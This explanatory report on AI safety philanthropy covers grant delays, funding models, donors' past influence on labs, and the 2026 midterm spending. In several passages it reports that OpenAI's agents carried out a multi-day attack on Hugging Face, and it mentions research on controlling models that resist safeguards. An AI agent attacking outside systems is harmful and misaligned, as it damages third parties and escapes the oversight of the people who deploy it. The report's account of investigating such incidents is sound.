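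Funders differ greatly in how quickly they decide. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, decides on its smallest ones in five days on average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, though it makes faster grants outside these rounds. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it approved $10 million for a new institute twelve days after the first conversation. The institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding, will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, which will take far longer than the approval did.

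The table sorts several kinds of grant by how long they probably take to affect what labs or governments do. The delays are rough estimates, not the funders' own figures.

| Kind of grant | Example | What must happen after approval | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant to a project already under way | BlueDot Impact, up to $20,000 | The project buys what it lacks | Weeks or months |
| Expansion of an established team | Redwood Research, more than $70 million over two years | Present staff do more, and new staff need hiring | Months to two years |
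| Political advocacy | Campaigns for AI liability laws, one of Tallinn's priorities | Politicians listen and pass a law | Months for a trusted group, years for a new one |
| Career change | BlueDot Impact, up to $200,000 | The person learns the field and finds a role | One to two years |
| New research organisation | Resolution, $160 million | Founders recruit, do research and persuade labs to use it | Two years or more |
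| University research | Schmidt Sciences and partners, projects of one to two years | Researchers publish and labs adopt the results | Two to four years |
| Doctoral fellowship | Future of Life Institute, now paused | The student finishes a doctorate | About five years |

News that makes early AI more likely raises the value of quick work and lowers the value of slow work. In the worked example from the case for urgency, increasing the probability of early AI, *p*, from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the value of quick work that helps in both cases from 0.28 to 0.46. It lowers the value of a project that pays off only by the late date from 0.08 to 0.06. A slow project must then do almost eight times as much good per dollar as a quick one to be the better choice, up from three and a half times.

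Even so, the slow project keeps three quarters of its value, and would be worthless only if early AI were certain. The delay argument would show that philanthropy as a whole is too late only if donors had no quick projects left to fund. That is hard to believe, at least if AI is two years away, because donors can make grants to established teams.

Even a good team may have too little time if the date is six months away. *We need unhobbled donors* discusses whether more money will still be useful in 2028 or 2029, since new staff need training and organisations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers and labs. It concludes that existing donors should give now, because new donors may not be ready in time and giving too early does less harm than giving too late. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* also thinks the time left for new projects to get started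 is shrinking fast.

### Work that labs would pay for anyway

Even a quick grant may achieve little if it funds something that would have happened anyway. Labs have commercial reasons to make their models safe, since an AI that harms customers can damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits or regulation. In a simple economic model, a company keeps spending on safety until another dollar spent on it would bring no more profit than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. At this equilibrium, the company has no reason to change its spending.

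Suppose that point is $100 million of work on stopping AI agents from taking harmful actions. If a donor pays a university $10 million to do part of the same work and publish it, the company needs to spend only $90 million. The donation leaves total spending on the work at $100 million and gives the company $10 million more to spend on capabilities.

The example assumes that the university's work is a perfect substitute for the company's. If the company cuts its own spending by only $6 million, the donation still adds $4 million of safety work. In the delay example at *p* = 0.4, donors should prefer quick work to projects that take years unless companies would have paid for more than 87% of the quick work.

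Some work would not happen without donors. AI labs have little to gain from methods that will matter only for much more powerful AI, campaigns for laws that would restrict them, or ways for countries to check that others are obeying a treaty. Companies don't automatically fill such gaps. The industry's joint AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with just over $10 million, has announced no grantees in 2026 and, according to Manifund, appears to be winding down. But corporate money for safety is growing elsewhere. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026.

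A lab also cannot buy independent scrutiny of itself. The Astralis Foundation, which funds work on AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, partly so that its grantees don't have to worry about offending them. Coefficient Giving plans to donate its shares in AI companies to an anti-malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI could have paid for an investigation, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust the result.

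A broader version of the equilibrium argument applies to society. Visible accidents worry companies, governments and voters, who then put more effort into safety. Accidents then become rarer, people worry less and the effort declines. The Hugging Face attack, for example, made many people more concerned. If donors pay to prevent smaller accidents of this kind, they may also prevent the alarm that would have led to stronger laws.

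Taken to its conclusion, this argument favours leaving some safety measures unused until AI becomes dangerous enough to take over. That would be reckless, because nobody knows when AI will cross that threshold, safety measures take time to install, and accidents can hurt people without leading to good laws. Nor can society respond to an accident by improving safety if it never recovers from that accident. So the argument doesn't show that preventing accidents is useless. It gives better support to advocacy, because politicians who have just seen an accident are more likely to act if someone has already prepared a law.

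Displacement is a much weaker objection to funding work that influences what governments do. Officials make the decisions, but they may need outside experts to draft rules, explain an incident or test a company's claims. A donor can pay for those experts without formal power.

### Whether the safety community has already lost

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts, asked whether the AI safety community had passed its point of no return. Its author had helped propose that companies stop developing AI if tests revealed dangerous abilities they couldn't yet manage. By 2024, this proposal had become part of a three-step plan. First, voluntary commitments and government red lines would provide more time. Next, researchers would learn to control AI systems that could double or triple the pace of research, even if the same methods failed on stronger systems. Finally, they would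 use those systems to solve the remaining technical and political problems, which was the step people had thought about least.

The series gives five main reasons for thinking that the plan has gone badly:

- Companies adopted weaker commitments than its author had hoped for, and even Anthropic later loosened its own.
- AI progress has been fast enough that nearly complete automation of coding by 2028 is a real possibility.
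- The most ambitious safety research, including attempts to understand models by studying their internal workings, has not produced a major breakthrough.
- Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, which makes the field depend on one company's judgement.
- The American administration opposes much of what the field wants and has made international cooperation harder.

Most of these are reasons to change what donors fund. If companies won't keep voluntary promises, work on binding laws becomes more important. The concentration of talent is a more direct problem for philanthropy, because donors need skilled people to hire. One reader called the claim that talent is so concentrated exaggerated, since many safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Another thought it plausible for technical research but false for governance and public opinion. Outside researchers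 do face an obstacle in technical work, because many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models and labs don't publish everything they find. Coefficient Giving hopes to draw some staff out of frontier labs with Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

The series nevertheless concludes that it is not too late. Its reasons for optimism include the American public's distrust of AI and large technology companies, the survival of government safety institutes and the labs' own safety teams, and Anthropic's success in keeping up with OpenAI. Fast progress has also made the dangers easier to see. In 2024, researchers mostly had academic demonstrations of risk, but by April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model from the public because people might use it to exploit flaws in software. The author adds that European governments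 might now take stronger action against an American AI project, although one reader asked what they could do to slow one down.

Another reason for optimism was that improvised safety methods had worked for longer than some people expected, and that models had not begun to consistently pursue goals of their own. The Hugging Face attack three months later makes this less reassuring, but it also gave politicians a concrete example of the danger, which strengthened another reason for hope. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic adds to the concern about speed.

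One reader objected to defining defeat as the point when the outcome is outside "our control", because other people might still steer AI well. Another thought that the 2024 plan belonged to one circle of researchers, not the whole field. Both objections matter to donors, because a funder whose usual grantees have lost influence can support different people, and a failed plan does not rule out others.

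### Who thinks it is too late

It is hard to find anyone who publicly defends the full claim that donors can no longer affect AI. More often, people conclude that it may be too late for some kinds of grant but not others. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) considers it disturbingly likely that alignment research will not be finished before superintelligence arrives, and therefore favours campaigns for regulation to slow or pause AI.

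*Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, written by a biologist in February 2025, comes closer. The biologist felt he had neither the technical skills nor the political conviction to do anything about AI safety. He reasoned that if superintelligence went badly, he wouldn't be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, few people would need his help, so he was inclined to give generously to global health while he still could. This is a reasonable response to feeling powerless, but someone who lacks the skills for safety research can still pay others to do it.

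No major safety funder appears to have withdrawn because it thought money had come too late. Several programmes have closed or paused, but Manifund's bulletin gives other reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, businesses and policy work, and its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowship to reassess it. Shorter timelines would be a sensible reason to do that, but Manifund doesn't report that they were the cause. Longview Philanthropy is closing one of its funds but expects to direct much more money overall than it did in 2025.

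The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has moved furthest in the other direction. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It gives shorter timelines as one reason for the increase and has a team that plans for AI arriving within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them, since money received now gives them more time to grow than money received in two years.

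A funder has an interest in believing that its grants still matter, and people who have given up are less likely to announce it than people who are expanding. Coefficient Giving's decisions therefore show that the field's best-informed donor rejects the "too late" view, but they don't show that its grants will work. It says a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from achieving more, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, a month after it said it was hiring aggressively.

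## What philanthropic money has changed

Coefficient Giving's growing budget shows how much it expects from future grants. Past grants are a better test of whether donors have come too late, if we compare each result with what would probably have happened without the money. Donors' largest effect on AI so far may have been helping to start the companies that now build it, and nobody can be sure this made AI safer.

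### Donors and the first frontier labs

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to hasten AGI. From 2005 it worked on AGI's dangers instead. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the first company that set out to build AGI, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. DeepMind might have found another backer, but according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, many investors at the time saw no clear commercial future for AI.

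The donors who founded OpenAI in 2015 wanted a lab that would build AI safely and spread its benefits widely without having to earn a profit. Elon Musk gave about a third of the money it received in its first four years. Its nonprofit status and its promise to avoid a careless race helped it hire. Its co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

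The arrangement lasted only while research was fairly cheap. In 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's board, because Altman argued that it could not otherwise raise enough money. The board could still dismiss Altman, but when it did in November 2023, employees and investors forced it to take him back within five days. The founding donors had helped assemble a team that an ordinary start-up might not have attracted, but had lost most of their influence over it. Without the donors, many of those researchers would presumably have stayed at Google or in universities, and the race to build language models might have started later.

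The 2017 grant to OpenAI is a narrower case, because OpenAI already existed. Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving, recommended giving it $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, help oversee work on safety and governance, and argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems.

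Timelines were part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation working only on reducing risk. This forecast has held up well, but it is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's work. Some of the grant's defenders say it did, but that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from explaining how.

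Outsiders also have reason to be cautious about the funder's judgement. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The funder disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI more of an endorsement than a financial benefit. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. If the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit or raise money, it also helped speed up AI. Karnofsky has since agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

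The money itself probably made little difference to the pace. If OpenAI spent the $137 million it received in its first four years at a steady rate, and that total included the whole $30 million grant, then without the grant it would have run short about ten months earlier and had to look for investors in 2018 instead of 2019. Its founding donors had also pledged much more than they had paid. The grant may even have slightly delayed OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. The endorsement may have mattered more, because a researcher who worried about AI could more easily justify joining a lab that the main safety funder supported, but nobody has measured its effect.

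Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. His wife, Cari Tuna, told Forbes India's *Change agents* that the investment came before it was obvious that AI labs would make money. At the time, both Anthropic and OpenAI described safety as their main concern.

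The investors got some of what they hoped for. Anthropic supports stricter laws and gave METR access to internal data that few companies would share. But it is one of the fastest developers of AI, and its models now speed up the research that produces their successors. Competition from Anthropic gives every other lab another reason not to slow down. Omidyar Network, a later investor, bought a stake in 2024 with the stated aim of maintaining Anthropic's ethical commitments, but Anthropic has since loosened its safety commitments.

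Anthropic's founders were well-known researchers from OpenAI, and without Tallinn and Moskovitz they would probably have found other investors, perhaps ones less interested in safety. So the early investors' money probably affected who owned Anthropic more than whether it existed. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their stake, worth about $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any gains can fund more grants.

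These cases weaken the "too late" view's assumption that donors once had control and then lost it. In 2017, $30 million could buy a seat on a leading lab's board, but six years later even the full board could not keep out the chief executive it had fired. A donor who missed that opportunity may therefore have missed little influence.

### The successes that Coefficient Giving claims

More recent grants have mostly paid for people and tools outside the labs. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists about ten successes from a decade of grantmaking, and the OpenAI grant is not among them. The last column of the table gives rough judgements of what would have happened without the money, which are not Coefficient Giving's.

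| Grantee or project | What Coefficient Giving reports | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench | Evaluators use these tests of hacking and biology skills before companies release models | Labs would have used their own tests, which outsiders could not compare as easily |
| Epoch AI | Journalists and the British government cite its data on AI trends | Much of the data would have stayed unpublished, since selling it is hard |
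| Redwood Research | The UK AI Security Institute now works on its approach to controlling models that resist safeguards | Labs and governments would probably have started later |
| Think tanks such as RAND | They studied how to protect models from theft and build controls into chips | Governments might have paid for some of the work |
| MATS, a training programme | 80% of its former participants work in AI safety and security | Some would have entered the field anyway |
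| BlueDot Impact | It has trained more than 4,500 people | Many would have learned less, or later |

Epoch AI and Redwood are the most convincing examples, because no company had much reason to pay for the first years of their work. The training programmes are harder to judge, because the number of students doesn't measure whether AI became safer. The MATS figure also includes people who now work at AI companies, which might have trained some of them anyway.

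Coefficient Giving is judging its own field in an article that asks other donors for money, but it admits it was too slow to recognise that better AI had made technical safety work more valuable. Another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for such work. Coefficient Giving has since funded it on a much larger scale. Its July 2026 grant to Resolution is its largest for technical safety so far, according to Observer, but it will take years to learn whether that money was well spent.

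### What an outside donor can add

According to the same article, outside donors can usually find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If so, being late to the field matters less for a donor who can pay for things that the main funder can't.

Part of the claimed advantage comes from matching. Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. If its marginal grant does one unit of good per dollar and a grant to the matched grantee does *v* units, the outside donor's dollar adds *v* directly and *v* − 1 by moving Good Ventures' dollar, for a total gain of 2*v* − 1.

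If the grantee is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, *v* is 1 and matching adds nothing. For the outside donor's dollar to do twice as much good as the marginal grant, *v* must be 1.5, and for it to do five times as much, *v* must be 3. The claim is therefore true only if Good Ventures is leaving much better grants unfunded.

There are plausible reasons for this. Good Ventures chooses not to support some good projects, and it may be a poor fit for some conservative policy groups. A group that works on European law gains credibility from European donors, as a right-wing group does from right-wing donors. New funders can also correct the main funder's mistakes, as the Tactical Opportunities Fund did.

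But the estimate compares grants that Coefficient Giving selects for donors with the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still makes, and any funder's better grants should do more good than its marginal ones. Nobody independent has tested the estimate, which dates from October 2025. Coefficient Giving's own commitments have roughly tripled since then. If the marginal grant now does less good as a result, the same multiple represents less good too.

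### Investigators whom the labs do not employ

Donors have had a clearer effect on how much outsiders know about the labs. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it turned to METR and Redwood, which both depend on donations. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Donors had funded the team before anyone knew what it would investigate.

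Without such groups, OpenAI could only have published its own account or hired a commercial security firm. A firm could have traced how the agents got in, but it would probably have known less about why AI models misbehave, and it would have wanted more business from OpenAI. The investigators' independence was still limited, because OpenAI invited them and held the records they needed. METR's study of Anthropic had the same weakness, though it changed several leading forecasts.

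Stan worries most that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much they are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). He suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI.

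Chen asked several people how likely the leading labs were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. A crash could leave investigators without money just as companies were cutting their own safety teams. The same discussion also raised the possibility that safety funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

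### The 2026 midterm elections

Safety advocates also spent heavily on the American congressional elections of November 2026. They and their opponents used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which investors and AI executives launched in August 2025, wanted light national regulation in place of state laws. Public First supported candidates who favoured stricter oversight. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the figure for Anthropic's share comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

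| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Contest over Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

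The win rates are weak evidence of which group used its money better, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report that Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarises. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

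Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written one of the country's most far-reaching state laws on AI. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both groups largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in most general elections. An analysis by The Intercept, described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Many of these candidates would therefore have won in November without either group.

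Money could have mattered more in the primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates. Public First spent over $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary and helps lead House Democrats' work on AI. It spent the most on Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost his primary in June, even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

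Leading the Future gained little from defeating him. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The contest also spurred safety donors to give more, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. Other politicians the group supported turned out to favour rules it opposed. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and backed state AI regulation.

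Public opinion probably constrained politicians more than either group's money. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending. Safety money may still have encouraged politicians to support regulation, since they could expect help if Leading the Future attacked them. Without that money, Bores's defeat might have frightened more of them.

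Companies' capital spending exceeds safety donations by 400 to 1, but in the election fight between these two groups, the side that wanted regulation spent slightly more. Leading the Future was only part of the opposition, however. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes, mainly to help Republicans, and Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Half of the money Public First raised came from an AI company with its own commercial interests. The contest shows that the industry's political spending can face serious opposition, but charities did not provide that opposition alone.

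Getting a law through Congress is also harder than winning a few seats. A bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and the president's signature, so the industry needs far fewer allies to block a bill than its opponents need to pass one.

### The charge that a few donors steer policy

Some critics worry that donors have too much influence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in which wealthy donors fund fear of AI. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has tried to measure this funding. In Techdirt's *2023*, she calculated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem, with most of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. In October 2026, her map of the field's funding put the figure at nearly $3 billion.

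The new figure is plausible if it is also a running total. Her half a billion dollars by 2023 plus Manifund's estimates for 2025 and 2026 comes to $2.9 billion, without counting 2024. But a large total doesn't show how much political influence the money bought, because the 2023 count covers a whole ecosystem and treats grants for laboratory research the same as grants for lobbying. Fortune (2025) reports that an earlier map included hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and quotes the writer Matthew Adelstein's objection that the field is far from the single machine Sacks describes.

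The charge that a few people provide most of the money is stronger. Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 equalled about 60% of Manifund's estimate for all thirteen funders that year. Dependence on so few donors can discourage criticism. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a biosecurity and AI researcher in Washington who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding. The researcher complained that funded advocacy had led officials to assume existential risk was real without questioning it.

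The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a free-market German foundation, says that billionaires' money influenced research, public debate and political decisions. Its best example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and groups supported by AI safety donors campaigned for it. The governor vetoed it in 2024, which shows that donors who help put a proposal before politicians can't always make it law.

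The main political effect of philanthropic donations may have been to prepare people whom politicians could later turn to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a decade of donations created a supply of people who found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some donors now also pay to reach the public directly. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored one online video that drew 1.8 million views.

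The Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation then made politicians much more interested. In an interview reproduced in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, MIRI president Nate Soares says he had arranged to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through, asking how much time was left and what to do. Congress would probably still have reacted to the attack without years of donations, but it would have had fewer people to consult who had already studied the problem. Critics can reasonably reply that those donations also influenced which experts were available and what advice they gave.

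### Where donors can barely reach

China gives some idea of how AI safety develops without such donors. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, reports that independent AI safety work there has almost no funding, although China has 539 billionaires. It estimates that Western donors give $250 to $600 million a year. Ambitious graduates in China who care about AI risk usually have to take another job, because few organisations could employ them.

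Two laws from 2016 explain much of the difference. The Charity Law places charitable work under Communist Party leadership, and the state encourages donations to approved causes such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the security authorities supervise them. Many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90% of their money from abroad to getting that share from domestic sources.

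China still produces safety research. Shanghai AI Lab, which has government backing, produced about one in ten of the papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, and its director leads an influential group that writes safety standards. But the lab also builds more capable models, so its safety work has to compete for money and staff. According to ChinaTalk, the country mainly lacks small, independent groups that can study an unusual idea before officials decide it matters.

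The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of donations, because China's political system would limit independent groups even if they had more money. It does suggest that without donors, governments and companies would pay for some safety work, but for much less of the work that questions their own plans. Western donors cannot easily fill the gap in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large foreign grants even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk. The Chinese AI safety community that Delaney hopes to see would need either Chinese donors or the state's approval, as well as time.

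## When donors should spend if time is short

A donor who decides to fund AI safety can give the money now, or invest it and give more later, when they may have learned which projects work. But money still unspent at the point of no return can do almost nothing for this cause.

Suppose a foundation earns 10% a year on its investments. If it keeps $10 million for two years, it will have $12.1 million. Waiting is worse than spending now if there is more than a 17% chance that the point of no return comes within those two years, because the expected amount the foundation could still spend usefully is then less than $10 million. If waiting would also teach it to choose grants that do 50% more good per dollar, the threshold rises to 45%.

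This comparison covers a single grant. A funder planning a whole budget must also consider that early work builds up over time, and that a very large sum is hard to spend well in one year. Before 2022, most work on the question favoured spending slowly, and some estimates suggested spending little more than 1% of capital a year.

### A model of the best spending schedule

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to find the spending schedule that gives humanity the best chance of safe AGI. In the model, a single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year it decides how much to spend on research, how much on influence, and how much to keep invested. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or laws.

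Research and influence accumulate as the funder spends, under four rules:

- Doubling a year's spending adds less than twice as much, so the funder cannot make up for ten idle years by spending everything in the last one.
- Both can lose value. A new way of building AI makes old research less relevant, and influence over one lab is worth less if another takes the lead.
- The price of research depends on how much already exists. Early results may open up problems that many people can work on at once, or newcomers may need longer to catch up.
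- Influence becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it.

Together, research and influence determine how prepared humanity is. The chance of success if AGI arrives in year *t*, written *S*(*t*), is an S-shaped function of that preparedness. The first efforts barely change it, later ones change it a lot, and beyond some point more effort adds little. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

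∫ *p*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × *D*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *D*(*t*) is a discount for other catastrophes that could happen first.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending 3% at most. The 35% rate applies if safety is hard and the median date for AGI is 2030. If safety is equally hard but the median is 2050, the best average rate for the 2020s falls to about 6.5%. In an intermediate case, it is about 12%.

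The table shows how much the best schedule improves the chance of success compared with spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If safety is moderately hard | If safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 2050 | 12% | 12% | 2% |

These are relative gains, so a 39% improvement would raise a 20% chance of success to 28%. The gains are small when the problem is hard, presumably because even the best spending schedule leaves humanity on the flat early part of the curve.

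The best schedules reach their highest spending after the most likely year for AGI. That year usually falls before the median, so more than half of the probability still lies ahead at that point, and the funder's wealth is still growing. This makes the result less strange than it seemed to one reader, who asked whether it discredited the model.

### Trammell's criticism

The economist Philip Trammell, who has built his own models of when to give, thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, but he found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One was in how the model handled what Cook and Corlouer called a fire alarm, a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend whatever is left. They gave spending after the alarm a different rate of diminishing returns from spending before it, so the comparison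 between the two depended on the unit of money.

To illustrate the problem with invented exponents, suppose that spending *x* produces *x*<sup>0.5</sup> units of work before the alarm and *x*<sup>0.25</sup> after it, where the smaller exponent is meant to reflect that rushed spending achieves less. If the funder spends $100 million and counts in millions, *x* is 100, and the money produces 10 units before the alarm or 3.2 after it. If the funder counts in billions, *x* is 0.1, and the results are 0.32 and 0.56. Rushed spending now appears to achieve more, although only the unit has changed.

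Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm, so this error did not affect them. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later result by a constant, which makes the ratio the same in any unit.

Trammell's other objection is harder to answer. If several funders respond to one another's decisions, each has to predict what the others will do, and the problem becomes a game that quickly gets too complicated to solve. Cook thought that treating the field as one big funder was accurate enough, because its members shared a goal. That is less plausible now than it was in 2022, because Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and thousands of Anthropic employees will all make separate decisions.

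Other inputs have changed too. The shortest timeline in the main results had a median of 2030, while the AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. Donors lost the FTX money, but AI companies have since created much larger fortunes. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has already moved in the direction Cook and Corlouer recommended, increasing its yearly commitments to AI safety about sixfold since 2024.

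A donor could also react too strongly to the new forecasts. Zvi, in *AI #194*, accepts that there is a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but thinks many people have updated too far. He advises preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal. A funder that plans to spend the last of its money in 2027 is not prepared for the second possibility.

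### The case for giving early

In 2026, the case for front-loading (spending a charitable budget early instead of spreading or investing it) depends partly on politics. Candidates for the 2028 presidential election are choosing their positions on AI now, and many of those positions will be settled before money that arrives in 2028 can influence them. Think tanks also need time to earn officials' trust, and one founded in 2026 might have done so by 2028.

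Early grants may also affect where later money goes. New large funders will at first have few staff who can start organisations, so they will mostly expand existing ones. A $200,000 grant that keeps a promising group running for a year might allow another funder to give it $20 million later. As with matched grants, the gain is only the difference between what the $20 million achieves at this group and what it would achieve in its next best use.

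Small donors can also give money that large funders can't. In the United States, charities that receive tax-deductible donations face limits on lobbying. Nonprofits known as 501(c)(4) organisations have no such limit, but their donors get no deduction. Direct gifts to a candidate's campaign are capped at $7,000 per donor, so a thousand people can give far more than one billionaire. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, billionaires fund most of the obvious projects, but some candidates and partisan groups need small donors. Early donors may also support risky projects that larger funders have turned down, though this can also do harm.

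The expected growth in funding is a reason to give early, even for someone who doubts that AI will arrive soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, and that the field could soon receive that much every year. Suppose yearly spending rises from Manifund's figure of $1.85 billion for 2026 to $5 billion in 2028. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, the next dollar in 2028 will do 37% as much good as one in 2026. If returns diminish more slowly, at the rate GiveWell's grantmaker has used, it will do 69% as much. Investing the money for two years at 10% adds only 21%, so a donor who waits until 2028 loses between a sixth and a little over half of the good the money could have done, even with no risk that AI arrives first.

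This calculation assumes that the new money comes on time and that the field can spend it. The case for front-loading comes from someone who works in AI safety. That person had little confidence in the size of the effects but high confidence that donors should give sooner.

### Reasons to keep some money back

MacAskill and Taylor suggest that funders plan for AI around 2035, because funders have more leverage on medium timelines. This can still require early spending. A funder who wants China to have a safety research community by 2035, or American officials to have a decade of experience with AI, has to start paying for it soon. The disagreement with advocates of front-loading is mostly about what early money should buy.

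The better argument for saving is that donors may be able to buy AI labour later, if AI systems can do good safety research while people still control them. Cook and Corlouer leave this out of their main results because they assume that donors spend nothing after the fire alarm. The error that Trammell found would also matter most for this argument.

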